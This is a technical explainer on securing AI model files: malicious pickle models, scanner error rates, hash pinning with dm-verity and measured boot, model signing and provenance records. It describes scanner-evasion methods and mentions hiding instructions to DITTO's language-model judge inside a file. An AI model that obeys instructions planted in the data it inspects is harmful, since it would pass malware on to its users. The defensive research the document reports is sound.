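Estimates of how many models are malicious depend mostly on what the researchers count. *Models Are Codes* (2024) found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 on Hugging Face, or about one in 7,700. Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories by April 2025 and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. That rate is hundreds of times higher, but Protect AI flags any ability to run code, whatever its purpose, so its figure measures how many models need caution. As a vendor, Protect AI also benefits from reporting a high number.

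*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a tool that loads and runs a model on an isolated machine and records its requests to the operating system, such as requests to open a file or connect to another computer. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three sites between March 25 and May 5, 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, but describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware.

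One of those two opened a reverse shell. The model's description implied about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weights file was 10.2 kilobytes. It stayed on the site for three days and had 108 downloads before ModelShield flagged it, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had detected it. A user who compared the file's size with the model's description would have had good reason not to load it.

### Error rates and known bypasses

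Two teams measured scanners' error rates in 2026. Ali and Case used 252 harmless and 84 malicious models from an existing collection. *DITTO* used 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, including most of that collection. Each team had built one of the tools it tested.

| Scanner | Missed attacks (Ali and Case) | False alarms (Ali and Case) | Missed attacks (*DITTO*) | False alarms (*DITTO*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
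| ModelScan | 11% | 6% | 8% | 5% |
| PickleScan | 6% | 6% | 0% | 29% |
| Fickling | 98% | 100% | 1% | 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | 2% | 36% | Not tested | Not tested |
| ModelShield | 44% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DITTO | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 0.7% |

The rates in the last two columns leave out files that a scanner failed to process, about a fifth of the total for ModelScan. Fickling's results differ so much that the two teams must have run or scored it differently. PickleScan's false alarms probably rose in the second test because the team had added files that Hugging Face's scanners had failed to scan or wrongly marked as unsafe.

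ModelShield's 44% also reflects the kinds of files in the test. Of the 37 files it missed, 23 ran only harmless code, such as a command to print a message. Another four contained attacks that work only on Windows, while ModelShield runs on Linux. It would therefore have missed malware like that in the fake Privacy Filter, even if someone had put it in a model file.

False alarms are a bigger problem on a real site than in these tests because so few models there are malicious. When Ali and Case ran the four static scanners on 10,000 of the models, at least one scanner flagged 565 files. The researchers inspected them all and found eight malicious files, so nearly 99% were harmless. ModelShield caught five of the eight. *DITTO* also checked 21 files from popular repositories that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", and all were harmless. People who often see false warnings may start to ignore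 them.

A clean scan is also limited evidence that a file is safe, because attackers can test their files against the same scanners before uploading them. *PickleBall* describes two ways to evade a scanner's list of forbidden functions. An attacker can use a function that the list omits, since Python and its libraries offer many ways to do the same thing, or reach a forbidden function indirectly through a module that the scanner allows.

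Scanners may also fail to find the pickle. PyTorch and other libraries can load pickles from several kinds of compressed or packed file, and a scanner has to unpack each kind as the library would. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) identified 22 ways in which libraries load pickles and found that scanners entirely missed 19 of them. It also listed 133 functions that an attacker could use, up to 89% of which got past even the best scanner. The researchers reported these gaps to the vendors, who may have closed some since. But *ShadowPickle* (July 2026) reported a new set of disguised attacks, and neither PickleScan nor ModelScan detected any of them in one test.

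Newer tools try to assess how a file uses a function instead of only checking the function's name. DITTO simulates the loading process and gives the suspicious steps to a language model, which assesses whether they look malicious. This accounts for its low error rates, but its accuracy depends on the language model. When the researchers replaced their usual model with the small GPT-4.1 nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. An attacker could also hide instructions to the language model in the file. DITTO detected the one such attempt the researchers described, but they acknowledge that a more sophisticated one might succeed.

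For someone who has to load a pickle, a scanner warning is a reason to inspect the file or look for a SafeTensors version. Even if the scan finds nothing, they should use PyTorch's restricted loader on an isolated machine.

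## Pinning a model's hash in an operating-system image

An organisation that already knows which model it wants can record that model's hash in advance and refuse any other file. This is simpler than malware scanning, which has to classify unfamiliar files.

The hash has to be somewhere an attacker can't easily change it, so one listed beside the download is not enough.

The hash is safer in the operating-system image, the packaged copy of the system that a machine starts from. Suppose a company runs Heron on 500 laptops. Its administrator puts the hash of the approved weights in the image, signs the image and sets the laptops to use it read-only. The program that loads Heron hashes the weights and stops if the result differs from the hash in the image. An attacker who swaps the weights would also have to change the image, which would invalidate its signature. The hash can instead go in a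 separate configuration file if the signed image contains that file's hash.

### One hash, many hashes or a tree

The simplest choice is one hash per file. If Heron's 140 gigabytes are in 30 files, the administrator needs only 30 hashes of 32 bytes each. But a program has to read a whole file before it can verify any part of it.

With one hash per tensor, a program that loads only some of the tensors can check just those. The hashes also stay the same if someone repackages the tensors without changing their bytes, as happened when the newer llama.cpp release wrote identical weights with different metadata. But the administrator has to hash the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata separately.

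A Merkle tree allows very small parts of the data to be checked. The builder splits the data into blocks and hashes each one, then hashes groups of those hashes, and repeats until one hash is left. A change anywhere in the data changes this root hash.

Linux commonly uses blocks of 4,096 bytes. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so 128 hashes fit in a block and each block of hashes has up to 128 branches. For Heron, the tree looks like this:

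| Level | Number of blocks |
|---|---|
| The weights | 34,179,688 |
| First level of hashes | 267,029 |
| Second level | 2,087 |
| Third level | 17 |
| Fourth level | 1 |

The root hash is the hash of the single block at the top. The four levels of hashes take up about 1.1 gigabytes, or 0.8% of the size of the weights. To check one block of weights, the computer hashes that block and one block from each level above it, about 20 kilobytes in all. A tree that combined hashes in pairs would need 26 levels and about twice the storage for hashes.

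Linux can build such a tree for a whole disk volume or, with fs-verity, for a single file. According to a copy of its documentation from AlmaLinux, a Linux distribution, fs-verity makes the file read-only and checks every later read against the tree. This would suit someone with one GGUF file, but a program still has to retrieve the file's root hash and compare it with the pinned one.

### How dm-verity checks each read

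The tool for whole volumes is dm-verity, which is part of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* explains how it works:

1. The administrator puts the files on a volume and runs a program called veritysetup, which builds the tree and prints the root hash.
2. When the machine starts, the system gives the kernel the volume, the tree and the expected root hash.
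3. When a program asks for data, the kernel reads the relevant blocks and hashes them.
4. The kernel compares the results with the tree, level by level, up to the root hash.
5. If everything matches, the program gets the data. Otherwise, the read fails.

The hash tree can be on the same untrusted disk as the weights. If an attacker changes a block and its hash, the hash one level up no longer matches, and so on up to the root hash, which is in the signed image. The kernel cannot check the root hash against the data, so the documentation says that this hash "should be trusted".

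The kernel does the checking, so the program that loads the model needs no changes. But an administrator can weaken the check with options such as ignore_corruption, which logs a mismatch and lets the read continue. ArchWiki, the manual for another Linux distribution, warns that by default a mismatch only prints an error and does not stop untrusted code. The kernel documentation, which is the better authority here, says that the read normally fails. Anyone auditing a machine should still check the options as well as the root hash.

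### The gap between checking and reading

A program could instead hash the whole weights file just before loading it. But it would read the file once to compute the hash and again to load the model, so someone who controls the disk could supply the right file the first time and a different one the second.

On a laptop, an attacker with that much control could probably do worse things. On a rented server, the hosting company controls the storage and the hypervisor, the program that runs customers' virtual machines. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models for customers on specially protected servers, says it uses dm-verity for this reason. A signature check when the files arrive would not stop a malicious hypervisor from changing the disk afterwards.

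dm-verity closes the gap because the kernel checks the same bytes that it hands to the program. Its check_at_most_once option gives up part of this protection to save time. The kernel then checks each block of data only on the first read, so it detects changes that someone made while the machine was off but can miss those made while it is running. Another way to close the gap is to copy the file into protected memory, hash the copy and load the model from it, but for the original Heron that would take 140 gigabytes of memory.

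Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, the program no longer reads them from the disk, so dm-verity adds no overhead but also can't detect changes to the copy in memory. The processor and the GPU have to prevent those changes.

### Measured boot

An attacker who could change the kernel or the root hash it receives could bypass dm-verity, so the machine has to protect everything that runs before the weights load.

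Secure boot checks the signature on each piece of startup software and refuses to run anything unapproved. Measured boot records what ran. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes it as startup software adding measurements of the code or configuration it loads to special registers in a security chip. The chip combines each measurement, which is a hash, with the register's old value to calculate the new one, so software that runs later cannot erase an entry or restore an earlier value. The hardware can then sign the values to produce an attestation, which a remote computer can compare with the values it expects.

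Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes how the company connects this record to a model's weights:

1. The processor measures the firmware, which is the first code to run.
2. It measures the kernel and the kernel's command line, a short line of startup settings. That line contains the hash of a configuration file.
3. A startup program hashes the configuration file on the disk and checks that it matches.
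4. The configuration file contains the root hash of the weights volume, which dm-verity uses to check every read.
5. The startup program checks that each NVIDIA GPU is running in its protected mode, and stops the machine from starting if one is not.

The processor measures a line of text, not the weights themselves. That line determines the configuration file, which in turn determines the root hash and every byte of the volume. The configuration file also contains the command that starts the program that runs the model, so the attestation covers that program's settings too.

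AWS once left a gap in a similar chain. Its attestable machine images are read-only systems, and according to AWS's *Attestable AMIs*, the kernel command line contains the root hash of the system volume. Miggo describes how, if Secure Boot was off, someone with access to a customer's account could add a second command line that turned off the integrity check. PCR4, the register for the boot program, still had its expected value, so a remote check of it would have passed. AWS responded by adding a default check of PCR12, the register that records any command line supplied from outside. A remote checker therefore has to know which registers to check and what values to expect.

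### Modelwrap, a documented example

Tinfoil has published Modelwrap, its tool for pinning model weights, with unusually full documentation. The company sells the service that depends on Modelwrap, and it took all the measurements below itself.

Modelwrap downloads a model from Hugging Face at a fixed commit and checks the files against the site's hashes. It then packs them into a read-only file system and builds a dm-verity tree. Building takes longer for larger models, but Tinfoil has to do it only once for each version:

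| Model | Size | Build time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 5 seconds |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 4 minutes 5 seconds |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 minutes 25 seconds |

At the rate for GPT-OSS-120B, Heron would take about three minutes. The tree added about 0.8% to the size of each model, which agrees with the calculation for Heron.

Users would notice the slowdown from verification when the model loads. On fast solid-state drives, reading the files took about 80% longer with verification when none of the data was already in memory. If Heron took 40 seconds to load without verification, it would take 72 seconds with it. A server usually loads its model only once, when it starts, and then runs at full speed. Tinfoil expects improvements in Linux 6.19 to speed up these reads by roughly 35%.

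Anyone can check a pin for a public model by running Modelwrap on the same commit. Tinfoil's *Model weights* gives a sample entry for Google's Gemma 4 31B. It contains the repository's name, the full commit identifier, the root hash and the position where the data ends. That position is about 62.6 gigabytes, roughly the space 31 billion weights take up at two bytes each.

The rebuilt volume has to match byte for byte, so how it is packed matters, as with a release archive. Tinfoil therefore numbers each set of packing rules and never changes a set after publishing it. Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026) shows that the tool runs in a fixed container with exact versions of the programs that build the file system and the tree.

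The volume's hash area normally begins with a small header that describes how to read the tree, and whoever controls the disk can change it. In version 0.2.1, from July 2026, Tinfoil added functions that let a machine open the volume without reading the header. The machine takes the size of the data from the attested configuration and works out the other settings from the model's name and commit. This removes one more untrusted input that a parser could mishandle.

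Before a customer sends a prompt, Tinfoil's software on the customer's computer checks the server's attestation. It confirms that the processor's manufacturer vouches for the signature, then compares the measurements with those in a public log. Finally, it checks that the encrypted connection ends inside the attested machine, because otherwise an impostor could forward a genuine server's attestation and read the prompt.

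Companies can use the same method for private weights. Outsiders can't rebuild the volume in that case, but an unchanged root hash still shows customers that they are getting the same model each time.

COCOON, a decentralised network for running AI models, has a similar design. According to COCOON's *GPU Confidential Computing*, each machine that offers a model advertises the model's name together with its dm-verity hash. COCOON also publishes the commands for rebuilding a model's image, so anyone can compare the result with the advertised name. According to *TDX and Guest Images*, an Intel processor signs one measurement for the firmware and four for what runs later. The last of the four includes the hash of the configuration.

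### Weights inside the image or beside it

The administrator of the 500 laptops could put Heron's weights in the system image itself. One signature would then cover everything, and nobody could pair the system with the wrong model. But a quantised Heron takes up 40 gigabytes, and the administrator would have to build and distribute an image of at least that size for every small security fix.

Storing the weights separately and putting only their hash in the image avoids this. Tinfoil says it does this so that it can use one system image with many models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper on running models without revealing the weights or the users' data, also recommends a loading program that works with different models. The main reason it gives is to keep the model owner's secrets out of the program, since anyone can take it apart.

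ChromeOS, Google's operating system for laptops, follows the second approach. The space for its core files is fixed, and Google's *Extending rootfs space on ChromeOS using DLC* warns that the system would eventually fail to start if developers kept adding to them. Google therefore delivers large AI models as "downloadable content". Chromium's *DLC Developer Guide* explains that the download goes to a writable part of the disk, while the data for verifying it goes in the protected core. The build code has fields for a SHA-256 hash of the download and for dm-verity's settings.

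The separation saves space, but according to the guide, developers still cannot release such content on their own schedule, because the expected hash is part of the system and changes only with a system release. Google also advises keeping in the core anything that the machine needs to start, since a download can go missing.

### Apple and Android

Apple protects the system files on its devices with a hash tree. Apple's *Signed system volume security* explains that the root hash, which Apple calls a seal, covers every byte of the system volume. On Macs with Apple processors, the startup program checks the seal before it runs the kernel, and the system then checks data as it reads it. Mac owners can turn this protection off, but iPhone owners cannot. *An analysis of iBoot’s Image4 parser* (amarioguy, 2025) found that Apple signs one manifest containing the hashes of all the startup components,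 and that since iOS 15 this manifest has included the system volume's root hash.

Apple uses the same protection for AI models in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), its service for requests too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* says the protection covers "all code and model assets". A user's device sends a request only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in a public log, and Apple promises to publish each release's software within 90 days.

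Outsiders can inspect that software, but they cannot fully confirm how Apple made it. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, note that Apple has released only part of the source code and that outsiders cannot rebuild the programs. They also found that the live service differs from the published code, so reading source code is not enough to establish what a server does. The published code checks the signature on one of the tokens that authorise a request, but the servers accepted that token even after the researchers had overwritten its signature with zeros. This check does not involve the weights, and a request still needed a second valid token.

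The researchers also had to judge from the service's behaviour whether Apple had changed the model. They found the same one throughout their experiments, from December 2025 to early March 2026, despite the announcement of a new model in January.

Android phones use dm-verity for their system files. For some later downloads, Google uses a public log instead of a fixed hash. One such feature, Protected Download, is described in a copy of Google's notes on Android's Private Compute Services. It checks a log to confirm that a file is an official Google resource. The notes mention AI models only under a separate, ordinary download feature, so it is unclear how many models get the stricter check. Google also gives instructions for extracting an Android app or system package from a phone and confirming that its hash is in a log.

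A log is more flexible than a pin because Google can approve a new file without updating the phone's operating system. But the phone will accept any file listed in the log, so it would accept a bad one until someone noticed.

Private AI Compute, Google's cloud service for private AI requests, uses a list of approved measurements. According to Google, a server receives its credentials only if its attestation matches internal reference values. The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed selected components of the service, including its public log.

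### Choosing and changing the pin

The choice of which hash to pin matters more than the cryptography, because a pin fixes a model's identity but does not establish its quality. Google (2025) describes models as "an uninspectable collection of weights", and hashing them does not make them easier to inspect. If the administrator pins the copy of Heron with the planted backdoor, all 500 laptops will load those weights and reject a corrected version. A pinned file could also exploit a flaw in the program that opens it.

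The pin does make testing more useful. If the company tests one copy of Heron, it knows that every laptop is running an identical copy.

Changing a pin should be harder than changing an ordinary setting. To change one at Tinfoil, someone prepares the new commit, replaces the old entry in the configuration file and publishes a release on GitHub. An automated job then computes the new measurements, signs them and adds them to a public log. So anyone who can publish a release can change the pin. The log makes the change visible, but it protects customers only if somebody reads it. A customer who wants to approve each change would have to record the accepted measurements separately and reject any others.

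Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple devices trust only software that Apple has approved, even when it runs on Google's servers.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that when several parties depend on a system, the others lose their assurance if any one party controls the build. They recommend that one party build the program and the others repeat the build and compare results. They also warn that an attacker who takes over an administrator's cloud account could edit the policy that controls access to a decryption key. Pinned hashes have a similar weakness, because an attacker who can edit the list of approved hashes does not need to forge one.

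The company with 500 laptops could reasonably require one person to propose a new hash and another to download the model separately, compute the hash and sign the image. The company would also need to test the image before sending it out. ArchWiki warns that a machine may not start if the root hash of the system volume changes and the startup settings still contain the old one.

### Old weights that still pass

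Suppose the company discovers the backdoor in Heron and distributes a new image that pins a corrected version. The old image still has a valid signature, and the old weights still match the hash inside it. An attacker with access to a laptop's disk could carry out a rollback attack by putting both back, and every check would pass.

The kernel can accept any root hash signed by a trusted key, instead of one exact value. The administrator can then update the weights by signing a new root hash, without rebuilding the image. But the signature on the old root hash remains valid, so an attacker would need to restore only the old weights and their signed hash to roll the model back.

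One common defence is a hardware version counter that can only go up. The startup software rejects any image whose version number is lower than the counter. If a new release is faulty, the administrator can still return to the old weights by pinning their hash in another image with a higher version number.

For servers, the computer that checks the attestation can do this work. The program that directs Tinfoil's customers to a model looks up the latest release, compares each server with it and repeats the check periodically. A server still running an older release would fail. The check depends on the program receiving correct information about which release is the latest. Tinfoil acknowledges that the intermediate servers that relay this information could withhold it, but not forge it. If one withheld the newest release, the program might continue to accept the previous one.

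AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that a customer can write a policy that accepts any image signed with a particular certificate, so the policy doesn't need to change with every update. The policy also accepts older images signed with that certificate. To block the old images, the customer has to create a new certificate, add it to the policy and update the images.

Revoking a model is harder when the machine is offline, because it can't receive notice that the administrator has withdrawn approval. One solution is to encrypt the weights and have a server release the key only to machines with currently approved measurements. The administrator can then revoke a version by changing the server's policy. However, offline machines can't load the model, and a machine that already has the weights in memory can keep using them until it restarts.

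Pinning the weights' hash also doesn't protect other data from rollback. Tinfoil offers customers writable encrypted volumes, and according to its documentation, someone could restore an older copy of a volume without detection. A model whose notes or documents are stored there could receive outdated information even if its weights are correct.

### Physical attacks on the hardware

A remote customer can trust all this only if the processor keeps its signing key secret. In October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that used cheap devices placed between a server's processor and its memory. WireTap and TEE.fail extracted keys that sign attestations. Someone with such a key could forge a valid-looking report that a server was running the pinned weights when it was running something else.

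These attacks require physical access to the server. Most outsiders don't have it, but the hosting company and its staff do, and attestation is meant to guard against them. Companies that rely on attestation accept, to varying degrees, that they still have to trust parts of the system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the provider must guarantee that the hardware's private key has not leaked. *Security Model*, which describes an encrypted service from the AI company Cohere, lists the processor, the GPU and Intel's attestation service among the things customers have to trust.

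Apple had planned for physical attackers from the start. In 2024 it said it photographs the components of each PCC server in detail before sealing it, and checks the server again when it reaches the data centre. It also designed the service so that nobody could steer a particular person's requests to a particular server. An attacker who broke into one server would then see only a small share of requests and couldn't choose whose.

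In June 2026, Apple and Google extended PCC to servers in Google's cloud, which use Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, according to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) of Google. Apple says it supplements those chips' protections with a permanent ledger of every Google server in the service, so a key taken from some other machine should not be enough to pass as one of them. It also requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data. InfoQ (2026) reports that the security company DigiCert provides a further check from outside Google.

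These measures make a forged report harder to use, especially on a large scale. They don't rule out an attack on a server that is already in the ledger. Apple said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer. Most smaller providers can't afford such measures, so a customer who rents a server from one has to trust that nobody with access to the building has tampered with it.

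A stolen attestation key would not help an attacker load different weights on the company's own laptops, because dm-verity checks the weights on the machine that uses them and doesn't rely on a signed report. The attacker would have to change the signed image, find a flaw in the startup software or tamper with the laptop itself.

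## Signatures and provenance records for training and quantisation

A pinned hash makes a machine load one particular file, but someone still has to choose that file. Before pinning Heron, the administrator of the 500 laptops would want to know that the developer published the original checkpoint and that the volunteer's 40-gigabyte file was made from it. A signature can show who published a file. Showing how the file was made is harder, because the main evidence is usually a statement from the person who made it.

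### Signing a list of hashes

An attacker can do harm by changing any file in a model's folder, as the malicious config.json files showed. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) therefore covers the whole folder with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. (Eoin Wickens also helped find the flaw in Hugging Face's conversion service.) For Heron's checkpoint, signing works like this:

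1. The signing program computes the hash of every file.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the developer's private key.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.

To verify the model, a program checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. If Heron has 30 weights files, a config.json and three tokenizer files, the manifest has 34 entries. Changing one character of config.json would change one hash, and the check would fail.

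The user also has to tell the program whose signature to expect, because anyone can alter Heron and produce a valid signature for the altered version with their own key.

OpenSSF's partners provide a free tool for signing and checking models. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the tool's October 2025 release still had "alpha" status.

### Long-lived keys and ten-minute certificates

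With OMS, publishers can choose how to manage their keys. Traditionally, a publisher creates one key pair and guards the private key for years, perhaps in a hardware device that signs files without releasing the key. This is simple, and signing works without a network. But a thief who gets the key can sign files that users will trust until they learn of the theft.

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids keeping a private key at all:

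1. The publisher logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which issues a token as proof of the login.
2. The signing program creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to the publisher's account for about ten minutes.
4. The program signs the manifest, records the event in Sigstore's public transparency log and throws the private key away.

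A user who checks the model months later needs the log entry or a trusted timestamp as evidence that the publisher signed it within those ten minutes.

| | Long-lived key | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|
| What the user has to know | The publisher's public key | The publisher's account name and login provider |
| What a thief needs | The private key | Control of the account, or a stolen login token |
| How the publisher might notice a forgery | Someone reports a suspicious file | An unexpected entry appears in the log |

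Sigstore advises publishers to watch the log for signatures they did not make. Companies that don't want a public record of their signing can run a private copy of the service.

*No, not RSA-2048*, published by the security company Chainguard on December 3, 2026, describes a flaw that could have let an attacker get around the ten-minute limit. Sigstore accepted a degenerate public key for Ed25519, a common signature method. With that key, one fixed 64-byte signature is valid for every file. An attacker with a single stolen login token could obtain a certificate for the key and a timestamp for the signature, then attach both to new files indefinitely. Chainguard reported the flaw on November 22, and Sigstore's maintainers fixed their Go, Rust and Python software the same day. The model-signing tool relies on the Python software, so anyone who uses it to check Sigstore signatures should update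 both.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all models published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA signs each model just before publication, so the signature lets users detect later changes to the files but doesn't verify how the model was trained.

The worked example in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* is Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature confirms that NVIDIA published this copy. A careless reader could also take it as proof that the weights are Meta's, but users have to trust NVIDIA for that. The instructions tell users to download the certificate from NVIDIA's server. Someone who took over that server could give a first-time user a false certificate, so it is sensible to save the certificate and compare it with later copies.

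Other publishers are less committed. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore under a company email address, but labels the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's data science site, that automatically signed each upload under the uploader's account. This would probably help adoption a lot, because publishers had nothing new to learn. But Kaggle signed whatever it received, so a file that an attacker altered on the publisher's computer before upload would still have got a valid signature.

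Hugging Face lets uploaders sign their Git commits, and it marks a commit as verified if the signature matches a key they have registered. An OMS signature is a separate file, so a publisher can also add one to any repository. The volunteer would have to sign the GGUF file separately.

### How long hashing takes

Hashing takes most of the time needed to sign or verify a large model. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) found that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor (CPU), depending on the hash method. At that rate, hashing the full Heron would take about seven minutes. That is tolerable for a download, but annoying if a server checks its weights every time it starts.

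An ordinary hash is slow on modern hardware because each step depends on the result of the previous one. Sentry uses a hash tree, like dm-verity. It splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of them at once on a GPU and then combines the results in pairs. With SHA-3, this was up to 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU. With SHA-256 on the same GPU, it was at most 30 times as fast, because recent CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. The most efficient version needed only 54 megabytes of extra GPU memory for GPT2-XL.

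These gains apply only to the hashing, so Heron's user would still have to wait for the weights to load from the drive. GPT2-XL was also the largest model Gan and Ghodsi tested, and it is tiny by current standards. The publisher would have to sign the tree's root hash, which differs from the ordinary hash of the file. Since Sentry checks weights that are already in the GPU's memory, a malformed file could already have exploited the parser before the check.

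A simpler improvement is to split large files into pieces and hash the pieces on several CPU cores. The model-signing tool can already record hashes for pieces of files.

### What a training record needs

Google points out that signing a model during training protects users only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. Users need some account of the training itself to judge whether anyone has.

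In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose recording the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and details of the run. A record for Heron should also cover filtering and, if the developer started from someone else's model, the base model:

| Input | What to record | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Version, size and a hash of the contents | The name or web address may later lead to different data |
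| Filtering | Each step in order, its code and thresholds, and a hash of the result | Two developers can get very different data from the same source |
| Base model | The hash of every file | The new model may inherit its faults |
| Code | The exact commit and library versions | A small change can alter the result |
| Settings | Learning rate, batch size, random seeds and so on | They affect what the model learns and in what order |
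| Hardware | Processor type, number of processors and driver versions | Different processors may round numbers differently |
| Output | The hash of the finished checkpoint | Otherwise someone could attach the record to another model |

Recording a dataset's web address is not enough to identify the data used in training. Many datasets are lists of links, and Gan and Ghodsi cite research showing that an attacker can buy an expired domain name on such a list and replace the data there.

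*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes covering a whole dataset with one hash, the root of a hash tree in which each leaf combines a sample's identifier, its label and the hashes of its files. Changing a single label changes the root. The training program checks the root before it loads anything, and stops if it doesn't match. The owner of a million-sample dataset could prove that it includes a particular sample by supplying about 20 hashes. The tree can't show that the samples were good, or that the developer didn't also train on other data.

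### What a quantisation record needs

A quantisation record is much shorter, because the job has few inputs and usually finishes within hours. The volunteer's record for Heron might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
output:
  file:          Heron-70B-Q4_K_M.gguf
  sha256:        5b1e…c07a
source:
  repository:    heron-lab/Heron-70B
  commit:        9f3c…41de
  manifest:      sha256 e820…7b16
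intermediate:
  file:          Heron-70B-BF16.gguf
  sha256:        17ad…905f
recipe:
  type:          Q4_K_M
  overrides:     none
importance matrix:
  file:          sha256 c4f2…38e1
  sample text:   sha256 0d97…b2aa
  settings:      200 chunks of 512 tokens
tool:
  program:       llama.cpp b10448
  source commit: 62be…f813
build environment:
  compiler:      GCC 13.3, release build
  processor:     AMD EPYC 9554
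  container:     sha256 a36c…1e54
chat template:   unchanged, sha256 71f0…d4c9
signed by:       volunteer@example.org
```

The source entry needs a commit as well as a name. With only a name, the volunteer could convert last year's Heron by mistake and nobody would notice. The manifest's hash covers all the original files at once.

The record needs the quantisation tool's version as well as the recipe's name. Q4_K_M stores most weights in about four bits but uses more for some tensors. llama.cpp's code determines which tensors those are, and a later release could change the selection without changing the name.

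The importance matrix contains statistics from running the model on sample text, and the quantiser uses it to decide which weights to preserve most accurately. Two volunteers who use different text can therefore get different files from the same model, recipe and tool. The compiler and processor also belong in the record because they can affect rounding.

The intermediate hash is optional but helps locate a problem. If a checker gets the same 16-bit file as the volunteer but a different 4-bit one, the difference arose during quantisation rather than conversion.

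### Formats for provenance records

The volunteer could publish this record as plain text, but software can check it more easily in an existing standard format. In the GitHub discussion *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean distinguishes between OMS signatures for integrity, SLSA records for how someone built a model, and bills of materials for what went into it. All three can use an in-toto statement as their outer wrapper.

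CycloneDX and SPDX are the two main formats for software bills of materials, which are lists of components. Both have added sections for AI models.

| Format | What it requires | What it permits | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| in-toto statement | The hash of the file and the type of statement | Almost any content | Rules about what a model's record should contain |
| SLSA build provenance | The kind of build, the settings given to it and the identity of the build system | A list of inputs with their hashes | Dedicated fields for datasets, filtering or quantisation |
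| CycloneDX ML-BOM | A name and type for each component | Hashes, datasets, architecture and test results | Any duty to fill those fields in |
| SPDX 3.0 AI profile | Basic details such as the supplier and version | Training information, settings, data preparation and links to datasets | Any duty to show that the information is true |

None of these formats requires dataset hashes or the importance matrix, though all of them can record the matrix. So a user who reads that a model "has an ML-BOM" still has to open the document to see what it contains.

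SLSA also sets rules for the system that produces the record, which is unusual. At its higher levels, a hosted build service has to create and sign the record itself, so the person who started the build has a harder time changing the record. This works well for quantisation jobs but less well for large training runs, because developers usually train on their own clusters with their own software.

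The best arrangement for Heron's volunteer is probably a SLSA record listing the source files and importance matrix as inputs, with an OMS signature on the result, though this is a fair amount of work for an unpaid hobbyist. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites a study of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA, which found that complexity and unclear communication were the main obstacles to adoption.

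An individual draft submitted in 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, also covers this area. Anyone can submit an individual draft. It carries no IETF endorsement and expires after six months unless someone renews it, so publishers should not treat it as a standard.

### Why a signed record can be false

A signature proves that someone made a statement, not that the statement is true. The volunteer could list the wrong source by mistake, a developer could leave out a dataset it had no right to use, or an attacker could take over the system that writes the records.

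Nesbitt describes a case of the last kind at Ultralytics, which makes popular image-recognition software. In December 2024, attackers published several malicious releases. The first came out of the project's own release process, so they carried valid signed provenance records. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen token, and those releases had no such records. The difference later helped investigators sort the releases, but a user who had checked the first batch's records would have found nothing wrong.

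Provenance records are more convincing when someone other than the person making the claim writes them. Nesbitt notes that the Linux distributions Debian and Fedora build packages from source code on their own machines, so their signatures cover the build as well as the upload. A model hub could do the same for quantisation by taking the developer's checkpoint, running a known version of llama.cpp and signing the record itself. The hub would then become an attractive target for attackers, as Hugging Face's conversion service was.

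*AIBoMGen* (2026) applies this idea to training. Its platform runs the training job, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a bill of materials. Users supply data and settings but not their own code, so they cannot tamper with the measurements. That restriction is also the system's main weakness, since the platform supports only approved workflows for fairly simple tasks in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework. It could not have trained Heron.

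Ordinary attestation shows which software a protected machine started with, but an attacker might exploit a bug in that software while it runs. The system in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) adds checks to a program's memory writes and to certain jumps between parts of its code. A monitor in the virtual machine's firmware carries out the checks, and a hardware-signed report links their result to the program's inputs and outputs. This is better evidence that a job ran as intended, but it depends on the processor's key staying secret and doesn't show whether the input data was good.

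Tan and colleagues propose a gate that examines a model's records before an organisation uses the model, then allows, quarantines or blocks it. In their example, a checkpoint arrives without a signer's identity and in a format that can run code, so the gate quarantines it and lists what is missing. The policy is sensible because it treats missing evidence as a reason for caution. But their position paper reports no measurements, and the gate could not have detected a false claim about Heron's training data in a correctly formatted record.

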